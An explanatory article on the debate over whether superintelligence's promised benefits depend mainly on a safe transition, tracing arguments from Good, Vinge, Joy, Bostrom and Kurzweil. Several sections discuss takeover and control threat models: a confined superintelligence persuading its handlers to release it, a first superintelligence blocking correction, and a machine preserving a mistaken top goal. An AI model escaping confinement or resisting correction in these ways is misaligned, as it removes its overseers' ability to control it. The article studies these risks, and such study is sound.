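# The view that superintelligence's benefits are possible and a safe transition is the hard part

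## What the view says and what it leaves open

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it to transform human life by about 2045, and to end disease and ageing in the process. Many of his critics accept that a superintelligence could do these things, but they doubt that anyone will manage to build one safely and regard this as the main difficulty. Tim Urban described this pattern on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015, in the second of two articles on AI. He had expected Kurzweil's critics to call the vision impossible, but he reported that most of them gave answers along the lines of "Yes, all of that can happen if we safely transition to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), followed by "but that's the hard part."

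The wording is Urban's own summary of what he had read, and he does not attribute it to any particular critic. He also gives no figure to support "most". The survey results he quotes cover dates and whether the overall outcome would be good or bad. The only person he cites at this point is Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for warning about AI. The passage he quotes, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), lists problems that a superintelligence could solve.

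Four months later, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) objected in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that Bostrom and Kurzweil are both famous futurists, so their agreement is little evidence of what anyone else thinks. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make superintelligence safe, and he shared their belief in the "radical goods within reach". But he thought that most AI scientists, and most people with a PhD, would probably respond to Kurzweil with the words Urban had expected: obviously that can't happen.

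That "probably" is also a guess, though a better-informed one. John Markoff (2016) gives it some support, reporting in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines keep making themselves smarter. But a researcher could dismiss the explosion and still believe that a superintelligence that arrived slowly would cure cancer. So as of 2015, the safest reading is that Urban's "most" describes the people he had been reading.

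### The terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far more capable than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community doesn't qualify either. It achieves things that no single scientist could, but it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a call to prohibit the technology, sets the threshold slightly lower, at AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

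Urban also distinguishes the speed of an intelligence from its quality. A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would get through a decade of human thinking in about five minutes. He expects the larger advantage to come from quality, meaning thoughts that people cannot have at all. A chimpanzee can get used to a skyscraper, but no amount of extra time would let it understand that somebody built it.

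Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions vary in how they set the human standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI in its glossary as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and proposes measuring AI systems against it by giving them the same batteries of cognitive tests that people take and scoring them from 0% to 100%.

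Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the period, beginning around 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition. Other writers use the word more narrowly. In 2003, Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" to mean only the possibility that superintelligence would emerge suddenly. Someone could reject that hypothesis and still expect everything Kurzweil promises to happen more slowly.

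Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers or users intend. (Urban uses an older term, "Friendly AI", which Muehlhauser said MIRI was moving away from because it made people think of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*.) Whose goals should count is a separate question, and the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

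An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition, quoted in the biographical article *Nick Bostrom*, includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosopher Émile Torres criticised the inclusion of lost potential in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023). Torres takes "potential" to mean a particular future, with superior posthumans, a colonised universe and trillions of digital people living in simulations. People who don't want that future have no reason to fear losing it, even if they rightly fear extinction.

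### Three claims that come apart

Urban's sentence about the hard part combines several claims that a person could believe separately. The possibility claim is that a safely built superintelligence could deliver the promised benefits without breaking any law of nature. A timing claim is about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The transition claim is that getting safely from today's AI to superintelligence is the main difficulty.

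Urban argues that a cure for ageing is possible because ageing is just the body's materials wearing down. He compares the body to a car, which could run forever if its owner perfectly repaired or replaced each part as it wore out. The body has far more parts, but he considers it the same kind of problem. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that biologists had found nothing to show that death is inevitable. Someone persuaded by this has accepted only the possibility claim. They could still believe that superintelligence is three centuries away and that controlling it will be routine engineering.

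A second person might expect superintelligence to arrive by 2045 and be easy to control, but think that ageing does so many kinds of damage at once that no intelligence could repair a living body faster than it decays. A third might doubt both that superintelligence will arrive by 2045 and that it could cure ageing, but still think that keeping it under control will be the hardest part of building it. Each of these positions is internally consistent.

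The computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds something close to the first. In his essay *The Singularity Is Far*, he grants that humans a century from now may have built superintelligent AIs and achieved eternal life. He thinks that this is less likely than his fellow enthusiasts suppose, and that it doesn't excuse neglecting war, poverty or disease in the meantime.

The possibility claim commits its holder to very little, because it is conditional. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Urban mentions, thought superintelligence would probably never exist, but even he could have accepted that a safe one would cure ageing if it did exist. The claim also sets no deadline, so a cure that took two hundred years of clinical trials would satisfy it. And it leaves open whether people should want the promised future. Wide agreement on the possibility claim, if there is any, would therefore be weaker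 support for Kurzweil than Urban's surprise suggests.

### Two kinds of critic

Urban's article describes two groups of experts who disagree with Kurzweil, though Urban treats them as one. The first group thinks Kurzweil's dates are too early. Urban names Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, psychologist Gary Marcus, computer scientist Ernest Davis, and entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet Kurzweil $20,000 that there would be no AGI by 2030. The second group, in which Urban names Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Bostrom, thinks Kurzweil underrates the danger. Urban estimates that about 20 of the more than 700 pages in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* deal with dangers. Kurzweil responds to the worry by arguing that people will merge with the technology, so it will reflect human values "because it will be us".

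The claim that a safe transition is the hard part fits the second group but not the first. Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves wrote that they "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur", in a passage that the online collection *Existential risk from AI* reproduces. But they thought it was a very long way off, because the hard part was building superintelligence at all. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, an effect they called the complexity brake.

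Urban places Bostrom in a separate camp from the critics of the dates, one that thinks superintelligence might come soon or might take much longer. Bostrom is the only source for Urban's generalisation, and he belongs to the group worried about danger, so his view doesn't show what the doubters about timing believe about the benefits. Davis, whom Urban lists among those doubters, had rejected both halves of the sentence three months earlier, in a paper on Urban's own reading list.

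### Who holds which combination

Leaving dates aside, a person can accept or reject the benefits and accept or reject the difficulty, which gives four positions.

| | The safe transition is the main difficulty | The safe transition is not the main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the benefits** | Bostrom | Kurzweil |
| **Rejects the benefits** | Torres (an imperfect fit) | Davis |

Bostrom holds the view that Urban noticed. He thinks a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty, but also that a well-meaning team of programmers could make one big mistake in designing its goals. His example is a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, which then converts first the Earth and later parts of space into paperclip factories. The mistake might be impossible to correct, since the first superintelligence could be powerful enough to block any attempt. Kurzweil predicts much the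 same benefits but expects the merger of people and machines to deal with the danger.

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and accepted neither half of this view. He mocked the "messianic benefits" that Bostrom expects, such as the end of wars and the near-elimination of natural pandemics. He argued that these depend on assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful.

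On safety, Davis called an understanding of ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would need to know what they consider moral, and he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to comply once it knew. He suggested a minimal rule that the AI do nothing that a chosen set of admirable dead people would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. He would also add a hidden off switch that the AI could not reach.

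MIRI, Muehlhauser's institute, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made. For example, Bostrom never said that a general intelligence would be easy to build or that it would be omnipotent. This weakens the review as an account of Bostrom's views, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about safety. Davis thinks that a machine that understands human morality would need little more to follow it. Bostrom, as Urban reports him, thinks that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, in which case a machine could understand morality perfectly and be indifferent to it. Davis did see some danger, and said he would not object to rules that halted AI research far short of human intelligence.

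The remaining position, that the benefits are false and the danger is real, is the one for which it is hardest to find a supporter. Torres comes closest. According to Jacobin (2025), Torres argues that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, and that this vision helps explain their obsession with AGI. Torres calls the promised utopia a dystopia for most of humanity and thinks that pursuing it and achieving it would both be catastrophic. But Torres mainly disputes whether the benefits are desirable and says little about whether they are possible. In Truthdig, Torres also found no plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. The harm Torres fears would come from the builders getting what they want, so better alignment with the builders' goals would not prevent it.

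### How hard is "hard"

People who share Bostrom's position can still disagree widely about how likely a good outcome is. Muehlhauser wrote that many of the worried experts were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, correcting Urban's portrayal of them as nervous and unsure which way things would go. Others were more hopeful. One researcher he knew gave a 65% chance of really good outcomes, and thought the other 35% or so was reason enough to fund hundreds of scientists to work on the problem decades in advance.

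Muehlhauser also disagreed with Urban about the kind of difficulty involved. Urban had imagined developers who get a system working first and plan to revise its goal for safety later. Muehlhauser suspected that for most designs no later revision would be enough. He compared the task to asking a security expert to make Microsoft Windows unhackable in three years. The expert would call it impossible, because Microsoft never designed Windows for that, and would look for a system built to be secure from the start. In a note added in 2017, he acknowledged that this view was contentious and that he gave substantial weight to the views of more optimistic researchers.

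Someone who accepts the benefits and the difficulty, and has settled on a probability, still has to decide how fast to go. Urban wrote that he had been going back and forth on this for a month. When he thought about the future of the species, he wanted everyone to take their time and be "incredibly cautious". But he also thought it would be a "massive bummer" if the cure for death came just after he died.

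## 1965 to 2003: Early writers promise the benefits on condition of control

The answer Urban found among Kurzweil's critics in 2015 was already about fifty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he attached a condition to this claim within a few paragraphs.

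The fear alone is a little older than Good's contribution, which was to put the danger and the promise into one sentence. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

### The last invention

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The machines could then do all the inventing, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided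 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The weakest step in the argument is from a better designer to an explosion. Even if a machine were the best designer in the world, each improvement could be harder than the last, and progress would then level off. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. "Odds on" means more likely than not, which is much weaker than the "unquestionably" he used in 1965.

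The condition is also odd because Good's machine would itself tell people how to control it, so they would have to trust its answer before they had any independent way to control it. He expected people to train the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they bring up a child, but he proposed this to help it learn, especially language, rather than to make it obedient.

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it.

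The 1962 essay is more specific about the benefits. Good imagined engineers starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moving up to a baby, and then reaching a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would then make giant strides every month. Machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could also give useful political and economic advice, which would be needed because the machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease and unemployment as robots took over the work. Good wanted the world eventually to have only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. Unlike docility, which is about whether anyone can control the machine, this condition is about who controls it.

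Good's dates were wrong, but his conditional claim does not depend on them. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### Whether anyone could control it

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted and accepted Good's argument, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the human era to end shortly afterwards.

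In much of his essay, Vinge looks for ways to survive the change. He thought the obvious one, banning the research, was hopeless even if every government understood and deeply feared the danger. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or by building rules into them. Vinge rejected both ideas. To show why confinement fails, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to the outside world, by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over what felt like several years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. People could refuse all advice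 from a confined machine, but then they would get none of the benefits they built it for.

He again cites competition as his objection to rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and rival developers would favour the more capable one.

The arguments against bans and against rules both assume rivals whom nobody can restrain. Both would be much weaker if one project were far ahead of the others, or if the leading countries could check on each other. The argument about the prisoner does not depend on there being rivals. Bostrom repeated it ten years later, writing that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it even if it could communicate only by text.

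That left what Vinge called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people smarter instead of building a separate mind. He suggested allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments, treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and connecting nerves to electronics. He thought this was probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence, since it starts from a mind that already works. He had also hoped to conclude that it was clearly safer, but he could not. One of his reviewers warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. This counts against Kurzweil's reassurance that people will merge with the technology, because Vinge had considered merging and found no guarantee that it would be safe.

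At best, Vinge thought, people would become their own successors and could live for as long as the universe allowed. But after a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would repeat itself like a tape loop, and one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had been. At worst, people would die out, or minds much like theirs would survive only as components of larger systems, which he thought might be more frightening. His remaining hope was that people still set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small nudge matters but the right one may not be clear.

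### Giving some of it up

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took prevention more seriously in his article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000. According to Doug Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, Kurzweil's case for exponential progress had prompted Joy's concern. Joy agreed that the technologies were feasible, and expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also accepted much of the promise, and described the dream of intelligent robots as "lives of leisure, restoring us to Eden".

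Joy's fears covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but with the new technologies, Joy wrote, "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". A small group or even one person could therefore release a plague, and self-replication would multiply the damage. He thought it was only a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself. He proposed that humanity first agree on what it wants, and then work out which research it can and should relinquish.

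The main objection to relinquishment is that it would not work, and Vinge's point about competition supports this. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil answered Joy that broad bans would drive the research underground. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments would struggle to verify an agreement to limit AGI, because the research also has harmless uses and is easy to hide. Joy's account of the danger strengthens this objection, because if knowledge alone is enough to create the dangerous technologies, inspectors have no rare material like uranium to look for.

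Joy acknowledged that ideas "can't be put back in a box" and took this as a reason to act early. He thought an arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun. He cited as a precedent the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, but thought they had started roughly fifteen years too late.

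McGinnis and Kurzweil give good reasons to expect that some research would continue despite a ban. But a ban could still slow progress, since hidden research on a small budget would probably move more slowly than open research on a large one. The value of the delay depends on how people use it and on what they lose by waiting. Bostrom took up both questions in 2003.

### Choosing the goals first

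*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) called for a better understanding of the "transition dynamics" from a human to a "posthuman" society, especially of where the pitfalls are. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper that Urban quoted, begins with what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom thought it would quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee. His list includes the end of ageing and disease, space travel, reviving people whose bodies are in frozen storage, and uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the same mind on a computer. It also includes weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power, and fine-grained control of human moods and motives. Some of these technologies would be as useful to a hostile machine as to a friendly one.

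He expected a superintelligence to be better than people at ethics as well, insofar as ethical questions have answers that reasoning can find. People could ask it how they would judge an outcome if they had more intelligence, better memories and a very long time to think about it. The designers would then not have to write down everything they value.

The designers would still have to choose the machine's top goal, and Bostrom thought the entire human future might depend on this choice. He proposed friendliness as the goal, with all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, receiving a significant share of the benefits. In Good's account, the machine would explain how to control it once it existed, whereas in Bostrom's, the designers have to give it friendly motives before it becomes too powerful to correct.

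He argued that a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly. Suppose its top goal is X and it considers rewriting itself to pursue Y instead. It would judge this option, like any other, by how well it serves X. A version that pursued Y would do less to bring about X, so the machine would keep its original goal. By the same reasoning, a machine whose top goal was making paperclips would keep that goal too, so an early mistake could be permanent.

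The argument applies only to a machine with one clearly identified top goal. Bostrom acknowledged that people may not have one, given their competing drives and ideals, and he took this as a reason to build superintelligence differently. If its builders produced a machine with motives as mixed as a person's, the argument would not show that its friendliness would last.

Bostrom also warned of failures that involve no technical mistake. The builders might deliberately make a machine that served only themselves, which comes close to the harm that Torres fears. Or a superintelligence might create a false utopia, a world that people would now judge desirable but that had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

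### Sooner or later

In the same paper, Bostrom considered whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk at some point. Humanity may also face other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If a friendly superintelligence came first, it could help people deal with those weapons. If the weapons came first, people would have to survive them without that help and then face the risk from superintelligence as well. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

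Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction if people face it alone, and that superintelligence carries a 30% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the chance of survival is 70%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years allowed researchers to cut its risk from 30% to 20%, the chance of survival after waiting would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so waiting would be better. "Great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict, and the paper doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other.

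Bostrom favoured an early superintelligence because he thought it would make humanity's survival more likely, and Good had reasoned in much the same way. This argument for speed does not rely on the cures for disease and ageing.

### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from the benefits instead, and asked what people lose with each year of delay. He considered advanced technology in general and measured its benefit by the number of people who could live around other stars. Those stars are already burning, so a civilisation that settles space later has less of their energy to use.

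His estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He gave one version for simulated people, who would live as software, and a more cautious one for biological people.

| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Capacity of each star | 10⁴² computer operations a second | 10¹⁰ people |
| Needed for each person | 10¹⁷ operations a second | – |
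| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost for each second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

Multiplying the number of stars by the computing capacity of each gives 10⁵⁵ operations a second, enough to simulate 10³⁸ people if one brain needs 10¹⁷. If each person lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For biological people, the figure is more than ten trillion lives a second.

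He assumed that these lives would be worth living, and that a good life counts for no less because many other people have one too or because it happens later. On these assumptions, settling space one second sooner would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom drew a different conclusion, because extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only its beginning. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts one billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, so a delay would have to last ten million years to cancel out the gain. If simulated people are counted, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives and the one-point reduction in risk saves 10⁴³. Bostrom puts the break-even delay at over ten million years and says that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should therefore make reducing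 existential risk their first priority.

The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it cancels out on both sides. The biological estimate therefore gives the same ten million years as the estimate based on Bostrom's computers. The result depends much more on giving distant lives full weight. With a discount of 1% a year, the whole future would be worth only about a hundred years at the present rate, and one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of about one year. Bostrom said that his estimate of the waste could accommodate some discounting, and noted that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods.

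The calculation also does not show that slowing down reduces risk. If a delay exposes people to other dangers, as Bostrom argued in the case of nanotechnology, then putting survival first favours speed. Later writers have mostly kept the part about extinction. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, writers who use the phrase to argue for protecting the long-term future typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, rather than the loss from expanding late.

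### If only existing people count

This calculation is based on an impersonal view, on which the value of a choice depends on all the good and bad it leads to, including for people who may never be born. Someone with a person-affecting view cares about how a choice affects particular people, and doesn't think anyone loses out if a possible person never exists.

Bostrom described a version of this view that includes people who will come to exist, but he explained in a footnote why, in practice, it counts only the people who are alive now. A choice large enough to change the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different children are born. Those children are not made worse off by the choice, since they would not have existed otherwise.

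For them, sudden extinction would cut short about six billion lives (the population in 2003) by an average of perhaps forty years each, a loss of 240 billion years of life. Bostrom considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view existential risk is very important but no longer outweighs everything else.

The comparison changes again if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have failed. He was less sure how much an individual would gain from vast resources, since Bill Gates does not seem much happier than people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into a longer life and a greater mind, and he saw no clear reason why further gains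 in either should become less valuable. A 1% chance of living for a billion years amounts to ten million years in expectation, compared with the forty that a person would otherwise lose in a catastrophe. This argument will not persuade readers who distrust small chances of enormous rewards, and Bostrom himself called it a long shot.

For those who accept the person-affecting view, dying of old age just before the breakthrough is as great a loss as dying in a catastrophe, so speed matters for its own sake. Someone with the impersonal view should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, but those with the person-affecting view have to weigh the risk of extinction against the certainty that people will die while they wait. No one now alive would benefit from a delay of two hundred years, let alone ten million. Urban's indecision in 2015 follows the same division. Bostrom did not work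 out how to weigh these considerations in 2003, and published a model for doing so only in 2026.

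## 2005 to 2013: Kurzweil's forecast and what his critics disputed

Bostrom's 2003 calculations did not require a date for superintelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave dates for most of his predictions, including human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Most of his critics disputed the dates, so it is hard to tell what they thought of the benefits.

### From computing power to 2045

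Kurzweil bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so he expects progress to be exponential rather than steady. By his estimate, the pace of major innovation doubles every decade, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every year. The doubling also gets faster, because a technology attracts more investment as it gets cheaper. In the 1940s the computer industry was a handful of projects, and by 2005 it took in more than a trillion dollars a year.

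Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors took over. He counts five such stages in computing and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, covers only the fifth. Markoff wrote in 2016 that Moore's law seemed close to stalling, but a stall would threaten Kurzweil's forecast only if nothing replaced flat chips in time.

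On the book's website, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the pace it ends on, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But progress in general has no obvious unit. Part of his evidence is a chart that combines fifteen lists of key events in biological and human history, which the physicist Theodore Modis had grouped into 28 milestones. The gaps between milestones get steadily shorter. But people know more about the recent past, so lists compiled today would probably show some of this pattern even if progress had been steady. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* similarly objects that he picks technologies that fit his law. The figures for computing are more reliable because calculations per dollar can be counted.

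To predict when AI will reach human level, Kurzweil first estimates how much computing it would take to do what a brain does. He starts with small parts of the brain that researchers know how to imitate in software, and scales up to the whole.

| Part of the brain | Calculations a second for that part | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina | 10⁹ | 75,000 (by weight) | about 10¹⁴ |
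| Locating sounds | 10¹¹ | up to 1,000 (by neurons) | about 10¹⁴ |
| A patch of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | 10⁷ (by neurons) | about 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ to be cautious. Copying a particular person's mind might require simulating every neuron in detail, which he puts at 10¹⁹. The method assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per gram or per neuron as these parts do. He calculates that an estimate too low by a factor of a thousand would delay the singularity by about eight years, and one too low by a factor of a billion would delay it by only about twenty-one.

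In 2005 a personal computer could do a little over 10⁹ calculations a second. Kurzweil's curve reaches 10¹⁶ in 2025, after about 23 doublings in twenty years. He brought this forward to around 2020, at a price of $1,000, by counting specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, so he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's.

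For his 2045 forecast, Kurzweil compares the computing power the world produces in a year with the capacity of all human brains. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations a second each total 10²⁶. He assumes that by 2030 the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so a year's production would be 10²⁶, about equal to all human brains. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so a year's production would be 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

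Kurzweil doesn't call the early 2030s the singularity, because matching human intelligence does not yet profoundly expand it. He does count a billionfold increase as the singularity, but he has no calculation to show why the threshold should be a billion rather than a million. His date for the singularity also requires computing power to more than double each year. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, which at one a year would last until the early 2060s. He thinks specialised chips and shared computers could raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, but that still leaves twenty doublings in under fifteen years.

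All of this measures computing capacity, not intelligence. Kurzweil points out that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock perform about 10⁴² calculations a second, none of them useful. The forecast therefore depends on the software, which he planned to create by copying the brain's methods. He reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of about two dozen brain regions. He expected that in the 2020s, robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside.

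### What he promised

Kurzweil expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing in the 2010s. Nanobots would then destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing, though there is a separate, long-running dispute over whether such machines are physically possible. In his account of three "bridges", a strict health programme keeps people alive until biotechnology matures, biotechnology keeps them alive until nanotechnology and AI mature, and after that they can live indefinitely.

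On this plan, a delay of a few years determines who lives and who dies, much as it does on Bostrom's person-affecting view. Kurzweil estimates that each year of delay to new heart disease treatments causes a million deaths in the United States alone, and he complains that regulators give these deaths very little weight against the risks of a new therapy.

He also promises an end to poverty and pollution. Table-top machines would make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and solar panels would need to catch only 0.03% of the sunlight reaching the Earth to meet the world's energy needs in 2030. He expects these benefits to spread beyond the rich, because the price of information technology falls by about half every year. The rich buy a new technology while it is expensive and works badly, and everyone else gets a better version later.

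Kurzweil's most radical promise is that nanobots in the brain would add machine intelligence to biological intelligence, and that the machine part would predominate by the 2030s. Eventually people could move their minds to a different medium entirely. Kurzweil admits that this might not count as survival. He writes that if someone scanned him in his sleep and built a perfect copy, the copy would not be him. Replacing his brain a little at a time would end with the same machine, so he suspects that this might be the end of him too. He settles on the view that a person is a pattern that persists while the material changes. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Someone who agrees with her can accept that a superintelligence could cure disease and still reject the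 kind of immortality Kurzweil most looks forward to.

### How much of the book is about danger

The table of contents that Kurzweil published lists the chapter on promise and peril at pages 391 to 426, which is 36 pages, compared with Urban's figure of 20 pages out of 700. The hardcover has 672 pages, but more than 170 of these are notes and index, so the chapter takes up about 7% of the main text, rather than the roughly 3% Urban's figures imply. Only about eleven of the chapter's pages describe the dangers, and most of the others discuss what to do about them.

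On AI, Urban's complaint is too mild. Most of the chapter is about engineered viruses and nanobots that copy themselves without limit. Kurzweil calculates that nanobots doubling in number every hundred seconds would need about 130 doublings, or three and a half hours, to use up all the carbon in living things, though he thinks it would take weeks in practice because nanobots cannot travel fast. Hostile AI gets two short sections, an item in the closing list of proposals and a few passing remarks.

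Kurzweil is more pessimistic in these passages than his reputation suggests. He calls unfriendly AI a more compelling existential risk than nanobots, and writes that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", because a greater intelligence will always get around measures designed by a lesser one. He sees no purely technical strategy that would work. On this point he is close to Bostrom, and further from Davis, who thought a hidden off switch would help.

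### Because it will be us

Kurzweil instead predicts that many competing projects will develop AI in small steps, each of which will have to win acceptance in the market. He expects people to use AI throughout the economy and then put it into their own bodies and brains, so it will reflect their values "because it will be us". In his view, the best preparation is to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds, and he admits that the strategy is not foolproof.

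The argument works only if people merge with AI, using nanobots to enlarge their brains, before a separate AI becomes far more capable than they are. Otherwise, that AI will not be "us" in any useful sense. Even if the merger comes in time, Kurzweil expects the machine part to double in capability every year while the biological part stays as it is. After ten years it would be about a thousand times as capable, and it is not clear why the values of the small biological part should still govern the whole. Kurzweil expects a "postbiological" era to follow and can only hope that human values remain influential in it. He also concedes that people disagree about what those values should be.

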